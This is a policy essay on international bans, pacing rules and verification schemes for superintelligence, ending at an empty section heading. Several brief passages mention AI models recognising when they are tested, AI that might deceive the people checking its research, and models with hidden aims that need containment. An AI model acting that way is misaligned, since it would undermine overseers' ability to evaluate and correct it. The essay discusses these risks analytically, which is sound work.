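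Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a government might cheat if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the two-state model, such a government would build the AI unless it considered extinction more than 19 times as bad as winning was good. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these odds are badly wrong, and that an alliance of worried powers could deter the government by threatening force.

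But a treaty matters most for the governments that don't share their view, and fear of extinction gives those governments no reason to comply.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a detailed draft treaty written for MIRI. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, restricts research towards superintelligence, and inspects the chips that AI needs.

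The draft requires every country to stop. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Nixon gave up germ weapons without waiting for other countries, which at least removed the danger of an American accident. Americans would gain much less from being the only ones to give up superintelligence if another country then built one that nobody could control.

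Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the ban after researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of control and a consensus was established that their methods worked. In 2025, Browne signed a public statement that sets similar conditions, including strong public support. These conditions allow for the possibility that AI is uncontrollable only for now, but Scher and colleagues think meeting them could take decades.

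### What the precedents support

Scher and colleagues draw on a long list of earlier agreements and laws, mostly for particular parts of their design.

| Precedent | What the draft treaty takes from it |
|---|---|
| 1922 Washington Naval Treaty | Limits below what countries already have, which forced navies to scrap dozens of large warships |
| 1946 US Atomic Energy Act | Government control over dangerous research |
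| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970 | A ban combined with access to the technology's peaceful uses |
| 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty | A numerical cap, in that case 150 kilotons for underground tests |
| 1991 START treaty | Exchange of data, on-site inspections and deep cuts |
| 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspections at another country's request, and domestic laws that bind private companies |
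| 1995 protocol on blinding lasers | A ban on a dangerous technology before it spreads |

They write that such precedents show that a plan can be carried out, not that it will work. Several of the agreements also ended. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty, and a new naval race followed. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after joining and leaving it. By their reasoning, even one such exception to a superintelligence treaty would be too many.

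Yudkowsky and Soares cite nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for checking compliance. The biological treaty is a poor example because it has no inspection system. For enforcement, they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. Bombing can set back a programme that depends on large, specialised plants, and AI also depends on large data centres. But unlike a centrifuge, a trained model can be copied, so it can survive the destruction of a data centre.

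Scher (2025), a member of the drafting team, discusses how AI differs from earlier weapons in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft was finished. He points out that people agree nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are dangerous but don't yet agree that AI is. He also says that superintelligence is more dangerous to its owner than earlier weapons were. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody controls could kill its owner too. If he is right, states have a stronger selfish reason to ban superintelligence than they had to ban nuclear weapons. The treaties in the table can't show whether states would act on that reason, because few of those treaties dealt with a weapon so dangerous to its owner.

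### Banning something before it exists

Most weapons treaties mainly govern the possession or use of finished weapons. A cluster bomb in a well-run depot harms nobody, so governments have time to decide whether to keep it or fire it. A superintelligence could become dangerous while its developers were still training or testing it, before any government had decided to use it. Rules on use or stockpiling would then come too late.

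This weakens one of Yudkowsky and Soares's comparisons. They point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. But North Korea did build the weapons, despite sanctions and international law. It held back only after building them, and by Yudkowsky and Soares's account, superintelligence would have killed everyone by that point.

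The Biological Weapons Convention bans development, and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk showed that a weapon can kill people before anyone uses it. But the Soviet scientists knew they were working with anthrax, whereas AI developers might not know which training run would produce a superintelligence. In his talk, Scher compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

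The protocol on blinding lasers, the draft's closest precedent for an early ban, is much narrower. It bans only the use and transfer of these weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't meant to prevent anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. Their draft has to go further, so it forbids any activity that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

The negotiators in 1995 could also describe what they were banning. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but nobody can safely test a system for that. Their proposed treaty would therefore presume that developers who exceed its limits without permission are trying to build a superintelligence, even if they only want a better translation program.

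The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. Under the draft, AI companies could still run their existing models and build specialised ones for medicine or driving. But they would have to stop making their general-purpose models more capable, which is the leading companies' main business. The laser protocol shows that states can ban a weapon early when they give up little by doing so, but this ban would require them to give up a lot.

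### Objections to a ban

The simplest objection is that the danger is unproven. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the probabilities people give are judgements rather than measurements. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%. A government could reasonably hesitate to halt a valuable technology on such evidence, especially since past predictions of technological disaster have often been wrong.

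The usual reply is that governments can't wait for proof if the proof would be the disaster itself. On its own, this reply would apply to almost any new technology, because people can imagine a catastrophe from almost all of them. It is stronger for AI because some of the people building it share the fear. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, according to Scher and colleagues. Developers usually have a financial reason to play down the risks of their products, though frightening estimates can also make a product seem more impressive.

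A second objection is that a ban would give the lead to any country that cheated. American officials could accept an unverifiable treaty on germ weapons because the United States was giving them up anyway. People who expect superintelligence to be controllable can't reason this way, because they think a country that cheated might gain permanent dominance over those that complied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that not building the technology could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

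Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a country that cheated would die with everyone else, but this will not reassure a government that thinks control is possible. It would need confidence that other countries would detect a secret project in time. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on inspections and intelligence for detection, and admit that it is hard to predict how well these methods would work. They say that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

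The third objection is that developing more capable AI may help researchers learn to control it. Such AI could find methods of control that people could never have found themselves but can sometimes check. A halt might delay this work, and it would leave safety researchers studying older models, which may not have the problems that stronger ones develop. For instance, models' ability to recognise when they are being tested became a serious concern only as they improved.

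Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to create and trust. The disagreement is largely about whether there will be a stage when AI is capable enough to do the research but not yet capable enough to deceive the people checking it. If there is, slowing down during that stage would be more useful than halting earlier. Nobody knows whether there will be such a stage or how long it would last.

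### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could hack its training runs, disrupt its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. No state would try to dominate, because it would expect this response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

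This idea avoids a serious weakness of the proposed ban, because it doesn't require governments to agree about the danger of losing control. A state that believed superintelligence was perfectly controllable would have even more reason to sabotage a rival's project, because it would fear the rival's victory.

In the two-state model, a state that built alone with a 5% risk of losing control could expect to gain 4.5 units. If its rival had an even chance of stopping the project through sabotage, the expected gain would fall to 2.25, and the state would still have a reason to build. To deter it, a successful attack would also have to do more than 4.5 units of damage, for example by destroying expensive data centres.

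The rival must also be willing to attack. In the model, it expects to lose 33.5 if the other state builds alone, so an attack with an even chance of success is worth at most 16.75 to it. If the other state has nuclear weapons and might retaliate, the rival could easily lose more than that by attacking, and its threat would not be credible.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were among the critics who questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in 2025. Nuclear retaliation responds to an obvious attack, but a government considering sabotage would have to judge how far a rival's research had progressed. Companies already have stronger models than the ones they release, so outsiders could easily misjudge this. A government might attack a harmless project, or wait until the rival had copied its model to places it couldn't find. The threat of sabotage also gives every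 developer a reason to hide its work and build data centres underground.

Sabotage may work better as part of a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose gathering AI chips into declared facilities, partly so that other countries could disable them if a state broke the agreement. The parties would define in advance which violations could lead to an attack, which would reduce the danger of misjudgement. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement might even lead to war, so their proposal carries some of the same risk of escalation. But they want governments to make the threat so clear that nobody would have to carry it out.

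### Limits short of a ban

Almost any control requirement can be worded as a ban, since "humans must decide" means the same as "machines must not decide". A practical test is whether a developer could comply and still build the system. If so, the proposal is a control requirement, as are most of the proposals that governments and companies have taken up.

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Self-interest works well as a basis for this commitment, because no president wants to give that decision away. But the statement did not provide for inspections, and it covered only the decision itself, not the AI analysis that might shape it. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep people involved in both informing and carrying out nuclear decisions.

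Cooperation between Washington and Beijing has since extended to other risks from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline can limit the damage from an accident or stop one side from mistaking it for an attack, but it doesn't restrict what either side builds.

In his November essay, which is mostly about American law, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build it safely. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers work and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice.

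He proposes that the law require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The law would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, by making companies wait before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one with little human involvement.

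Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The company also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could get longer over time.

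Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. In his version of the fog comparison, the driver near the Grand Canyon slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. If six more generations of models would lead to a dangerous level of capability, as he assumes for the sake of argument, a 14-day wait before each would add 84 days in total, while the legal wait would add 360 to 540. Even the longer delay would help only if evaluators could use the time to find hidden faults, and their tests are becoming less reliable.

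Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risk very small. That claim is Amodei's clearest disagreement with those who want a ban. If he is right, the uncontrollable-effects argument supports rules about how to build AI, but if careful work can't make a superintelligence controllable, his rules would only delay the outcome that a ban is meant to prevent.

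Other proposals are less specific. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Governments would need such tools for either a pause or a speed limit. In September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

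The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Browne wants Britain to start by prohibiting superintelligence at home, which the compact, as announced, would not do.

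| Proposal | Type | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Ban until conditions are met | Binding, with inspections |
| Browne's proposal | Ban until conditions are met | British law first, then an international agreement |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons | Control requirement | Political promise |
| Amodei's proposed law | Control requirements and a speed limit | Binding on companies in the United States |
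| Employees' letter | Tools for slowing development | None yet |
| White House accord | Control requirements | Voluntary |
| Manchester Compact | Control requirements | Not yet settled |

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. One objection is that such rules favour established companies. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks has a point about costs. If audits and resident evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up might have to close.

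Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, which start-ups can rarely afford to train. Some of Amodei's other positions are also hard to explain as attempts at regulatory capture. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite.

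A ban would affect competition differently. It would stop the leading companies from training the largest models, which only they can afford to do, so it seems unlikely to benefit them. But MIRI's draft treaty would let them keep running existing models trained beyond its limit, while forbidding anyone to train new ones as large. Newcomers could build on older models that had already been published, but not on the companies' private ones. The companies that led when the treaty took effect might therefore keep their lead for as long as it lasted.

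## What states would give up by renouncing AI

A ban on stronger AI would stop companies from improving their main product. Governments would probably also lose more than the United States did when it renounced germ weapons in 1969. The American armed forces had hardly prepared to use those weapons, whereas armies already use AI heavily and civilians use it far more. This weakens the self-interest argument for a ban, which assumes that states lose little by giving up a weapon whose effects they can't control, because commanders can't rely on it.

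### Drones that outlast jamming

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Most of these drones need a continuous link to a pilot, so both armies jam radio signals. Jamming can ruin a weapon that depends on outside signals. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shells fell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

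A pilot usually flies the drone towards the target and locks on to it, and AI software then steers for only the last few hundred metres, where jamming or hills often cut the link. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot who attacked what looked like a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it".

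CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since an army needs about eight drones on average for one hit at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

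But manufacturers have a reason to give generous figures, and a strike could count as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The starting rate without AI may also be too low. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and that only new pilots did as badly as 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. AI would then roughly double an ordinary unit's hit rate, which is still a large gain.

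However, one commander interviewed for *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) said his pilots would never use "pixel lock", which keeps a drone fixed on the image of its target, while they still had a video feed. He said it made them much less effective except against targets with regular outlines, such as antennas and air defences. Trees can also confuse the software, and it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, according to CEPA, another think tank. Both accounts could be right, because the software may be worse than a skilled pilot but still useful when the link fails and the pilot can't steer the drone.

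Armies can also keep the pilot in control by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. At short range, then, an army could give up AI guidance without losing much.

A cable is much less practical over 200 kilometres. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, drones with about that range, at targets inside Russia in three months of 2026 (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026). Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The RSIS commentary *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) counts 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian supply vehicles in May, when Russia had its first net loss of territory in years. It credits the drones with helping to turn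 the war in Ukraine's favour, though the timing alone doesn't show how much was due to the drones and how much to everything else Ukraine was doing.

Long-range drones also show that a weapon can be unreliable and still be useful. Only about 10% reach their targets even when they have saturated or broken through Russian air defences, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which summarises a RUSI study. A commander can still count on a large batch, because if each drone has an independent 10% chance, 30 drones have about a 96% chance of at least one hit. Using more germs would not have helped in the same way, because their timing and spread would still have been uncertain.

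Autonomy also lets an army fight with fewer soldiers. CSIS reports that a single drone strike can occupy three to six people. Even if both countries obeyed a ban, it would hurt Ukraine more than Russia, because Ukraine has far fewer soldiers and uses machines to make up for the shortage. If only Ukraine obeyed, it would face Russian drones that, according to The Strategist, already use AI to recognise targets and steer themselves in the final approach.

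### The Pentagon's plans and its dispute with Anthropic

The United States plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, though the memo says the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't arrive.

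The Pentagon also requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for the 2027 fiscal year, up from an initial budget of $225 million, according to CSIS. That is more than 150 times the annual budget of the American biological programme that Nixon cut, which in 1969 cost a little over $300 million in today's money. A budget request doesn't prove that the weapons work, but at this scale, giving up autonomy would be a much harder decision than Nixon's.

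The U.S. government has also resisted much smaller limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Cipher Brief, the military wants flexible models for high-stakes situations and sees a model too restricted to perform in combat as a liability.

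The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

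Both sides wanted the model to be controllable but disagreed about who should control it. The dispute is weak evidence of how the US government would treat an arms agreement, because Anthropic's limits would have bound only the American armed forces, while a treaty would also restrict rivals.

### Secrets and codes

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the American standards, so the published work doesn't let a spy read anyone's messages. But the panel expects the attack to improve.

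Other discoveries may be more useful to spies. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the existence of separate, unpublished findings about cryptography now in use. American officials urged a faster switch to new codes but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

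The agency's reported request would have kept some of the research going in fewer hands. A government might well want this if it saw both a danger and an advantage in the research. A secret way to read a rival's messages is valuable until the rival changes its codes, and even then the government can decode messages it intercepted earlier. A state also has a defensive reason to continue, because without such models it might not find out which of its own codes a rival had broken. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

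This kind of work also requires less trust in the AI than a weapon does. A computer can check the proofs in Anthropic's papers, so cryptographers can rely on them without trusting the model that found them. Even a model with hidden aims could be very useful for finding proofs if its developers could contain it.

### Civilian uses

OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the figures can't be added together. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. (Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a year.)

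A government that withdrew AI altogether would take away something that a large share of its citizens had chosen to use, although heavy use doesn't show that every use is beneficial. In a trial that Google DeepMind reported in June, eight weeks with an AI tutor raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. But Liu and colleagues found in October that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations.

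Stockpiles of weaponised anthrax had no civilian use, so states could give them up and keep the biology that civilians needed. The Biological Weapons Convention allows germs and toxins in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. Doctors can therefore use tiny doses of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, although the United States gave up its botulinum cartridges. AI is harder to divide in this way, because a hospital and an intelligence agency might use the same general-purpose model.

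Counting users overstates what states would give up under the proposed bans, however. MIRI's draft treaty would not shut down existing models, so today's users would keep most of what they have. They would lose future improvements, whose value nobody can measure yet.

A treaty would reduce some losses more than others. If two rivals both give up code-breaking AI, each loses access to the other's secrets, but its own secrets are safer. But if both give up an AI system that would have found a new medicine, neither gets the medicine.

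### The search for a substitute

When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, it could rely on nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Nuclear weapons would also help a state that had renounced advanced AI to deter an invasion. They would be much less useful against a rival that used AI to read the state's messages or overtake its industry, because a threat to start a nuclear war over either would be hard to believe. If the rival could also use AI to find missile submarines or disrupt launch orders, nuclear weapons might not even deter an invasion. That possibility is speculative, but it is one reason governments might refuse to fall behind.

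AI is easier to replace in particular tasks. Fibre-optic drones can replace some AI guidance at the front, and armies can use new codes without AI of their own. But a state would be less sure that its codes were safe if only its rival had a model that could test them.

A state could also keep its current models and stop developing stronger ones. At first it would lose nothing, but it could quickly fall behind a rival that continued development. METR reported in November that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the rival's models could handle tasks about ten times as long as those the state's models could handle.

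A state that renounced AI might hope to catch up if war seemed likely. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that starting then could be too late for military AI. Producing autonomous drones in large numbers would require replacements for Chinese components, and those replacements don't yet exist. Armies would also have to change their doctrine, training and logistics to use the drones well. Software is simpler to build and scale, but the state would still need chips and experienced researchers.

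Sabotage is another possible substitute, since a state can attack a rival's data centres without having advanced AI. But if the rival's AI made its networks very hard to hack, the state might be able to threaten them only with bombs. None of these options would replace advanced AI as well as nuclear weapons replaced the biological weapons Nixon renounced in 1969, so a state that gave up advanced AI while its rivals kept it would be taking a much larger risk than he did. If its rivals gave it up as well, the state would need a substitute mainly in case they cheated.

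### Whether only controllable AI is useful

Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that states would give up little by banning only uncontrollable systems, because nobody benefits when AI escapes control. Ukraine wants drones that hit the targets its soldiers choose, and companies pay for AI that follows their instructions. Such a ban might leave most current military uses alone, since Kostiuk and colleagues find that people in Ukraine still make the lethal decisions and that drone "swarms" usually consist of only three to eight aircraft. In the two-state model, a state certain to lose control would have no chance of winning *G* and so no reason to build alone.

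This reply is convincing for a system that everyone knows is uncontrollable. But control is usually a matter of degree, and an imperfectly controlled system can be useful for a long time before it fails badly. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 also intercepted Iraqi missiles. Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. They would have little reason to consider this unless a model too dangerous to release could still be worth running.

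The stronger objection is that the same research produces both controllable and uncontrollable systems. Developers use similar chips, data and training methods for both, and they may not find out which kind they have until late in the process.

Suppose a government is considering ten AI projects that look equally promising. Nine would each produce a controllable system worth 10 units, and one would cause a catastrophe that destroys 100 units. If the government could identify the dangerous project, it could ban only that one and lose no benefit. If it can't, it has to ban all ten, giving up 90 units to avoid a loss of 100, which is barely worthwhile. If there were twenty projects and only one were dangerous, a complete ban would give up 190 units to avoid the same loss, and the government would probably let the projects continue.

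What a state would give up under a ban depends on how well tests can identify dangerous AI systems before they do harm, and on how optimistic its government is about controlling them. US officials debating biological weapons in 1969 disagreed about how far germs would spread, but neither side expected better control to make the stockpile valuable across the economy.

### The closest match to germ weapons

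| System | Value to its owner | Danger to its owner | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| American germ weapons in 1969 | Low | High if contagious | Nuclear weapons |
| AI-guided drones | High, especially under jamming | Usually low | Fibre-optic cables at short range |
| Self-spreading AI cyberweapon | Low | High | Targeted hacking |
| AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons | Low if other forces can survive an attack | Very high | Human decision |
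| Superintelligence | Enormous if controllable | Possibly extinction | None known |

The closest AI match to a weapon banned for its uncontrollable effects is probably a cyberweapon that uses AI to find its own way into new computers, copies itself and can't be recalled. It could spread back to the country that released it, as NotPetya did when it reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. An attacker who wants to disable a particular power station would do better to hack it directly. The weapon itself has no civilian use, and a state could give it up while keeping the research into software flaws that defenders need, much as doctors need research into germs.

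AI that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision is also a good candidate for renunciation. A country whose submarines can survive a surprise attack has time to let a person decide, so it gains little from automation and risks starting a war by mistake. The danger would come from a single error rather than something that spreads, but the selfish reason for restraint is similar to the one in 1969.

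The case for banning weapons with uncontrollable effects fits AI-guided drones poorly. These drones are useful now, they seldom endanger the country that launches them, and control by cable can replace AI guidance only over short distances. There may be good legal or moral reasons to restrict them, but states that have them would lose a lot by giving them up.

When Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969, his advisers could see that the weapons were of little use to the United States. A government that hopes to control a superintelligence, however, may think it the most useful thing it could ever build. An uncontrollable superintelligence would be more dangerous to its owner than any germ in the American stockpile, but the comparison will persuade only a government that already expects control to fail.

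## Defining and verifying a ban on AI

Even if the leading governments came to expect that nobody could control a superintelligence, to ban it they would have to define it precisely enough for an inspector to tell a violation from permitted work. They would also have to let foreign inspectors into places where they keep some of their most valuable secrets.

### Objects, purposes and properties

The simplest bans cover a class of objects. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so inspectors didn't have to determine what a missile was for.

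The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans any biological agent or toxin whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. It has no list of banned agents. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing what a laboratory holds, how much of it, and whether peaceful work explains the amount. Vaccine testing could explain a few grams of anthrax, but not a tonne of it dried and ground fine enough to inhale. For amounts in between, the answer depends largely on what the laboratory's staff intend to do.

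A definition by purpose still applies as science advances. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, points out that this definition already covers germs that AI might design, which nobody could have listed in 1972. But intent is almost impossible to prove, and governments disagree even about what counts as a biological agent. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest over Cuban fields from an aircraft, and Denmark and the Netherlands held that the treaty didn't cover insects. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001, and a working group set up in 2022 has struggled to reach consensus.

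Bijl and colleagues suggest judging laboratories by visible signs instead of intent. Assessors would grade each one from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on technical risk, oversight, negligence and transparency, and could average the grades. A well-managed weapons laboratory might then score better than a harmless laboratory that is slightly careless. With a 4 for holding a germ it couldn't justify and a 1 in the other three categories, the weapons laboratory would average 1.75, while a careless laboratory with a 2 in every category would average 2.

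A ban that defines prohibited AI by its purpose would not cover the danger people most want to prevent. People who build biological weapons intend harm, so a test of intent could in principle identify them. But a company could build a superintelligence to cure cancer, pass the same test honestly, and still lose control of it.

The uncontrollable-effects argument suggests banning a property instead, such as having effects that nobody can predict. But the developer is usually best placed to say whether a system has that property, since it has the training records and test results. The developer also has the most to lose by admitting it, and might be sincerely wrong. Outsiders can't yet settle the question by examining the model because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, AI has no equivalent of the neutron count used to tell Soviet missiles apart.

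A strict reading of a ban on unpredictable AI would prohibit all of today's chatbots, since nobody can fully predict what they will do, while a lenient reading would let each government approve its own companies' models. The Geneva clause on autonomous weapons has a similar weakness, but testers can at least fly a drone past decoys thousands of times. They can't test an AI system that way if its first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

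### A limit on computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Their November 2025 draft agreement therefore limits the amount of arithmetic used in training, which inspectors can count. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one multiplication. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

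| Training computation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid anyone to train another model like V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. To leave a margin for error, they set the limit below the level at which they expected danger.

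A developer in the middle range would have to submit its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It could use only techniques from an approved list.

To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. The draft measures computing power in H100s, Nvidia processors widely used for AI. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Used efficiently, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so it would be impractical to exceed the main limit on a cluster that small.

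Inspectors could install cameras at the declared facilities, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check whether the operator had described it honestly. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent a data centre from training models while still letting it serve customers. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

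New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce them. But China is building its own supply chain, so new chips may become harder to track.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, spread it across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, only hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could keep track of so few people, but for the same reason a secret project might need to recruit only a few dozen of them.

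If a country suspected a violation, it could request an inspection at short notice. Once the agreement's executive council approved, the accused country would have 24 hours to open the site. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so as written either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it.

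A government whose request was blocked would still have its spies and satellites, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers. The draft begins with sanctions, but it also allows any member with credible evidence to act on its own by sabotaging a project, seizing its chips or, as a last resort, bombing it. The council would review the attack afterwards. A veto meant to reassure the two main powers could therefore block the safest way to settle a suspicion while leaving the most dangerous ones available.

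### How a threshold loses its force

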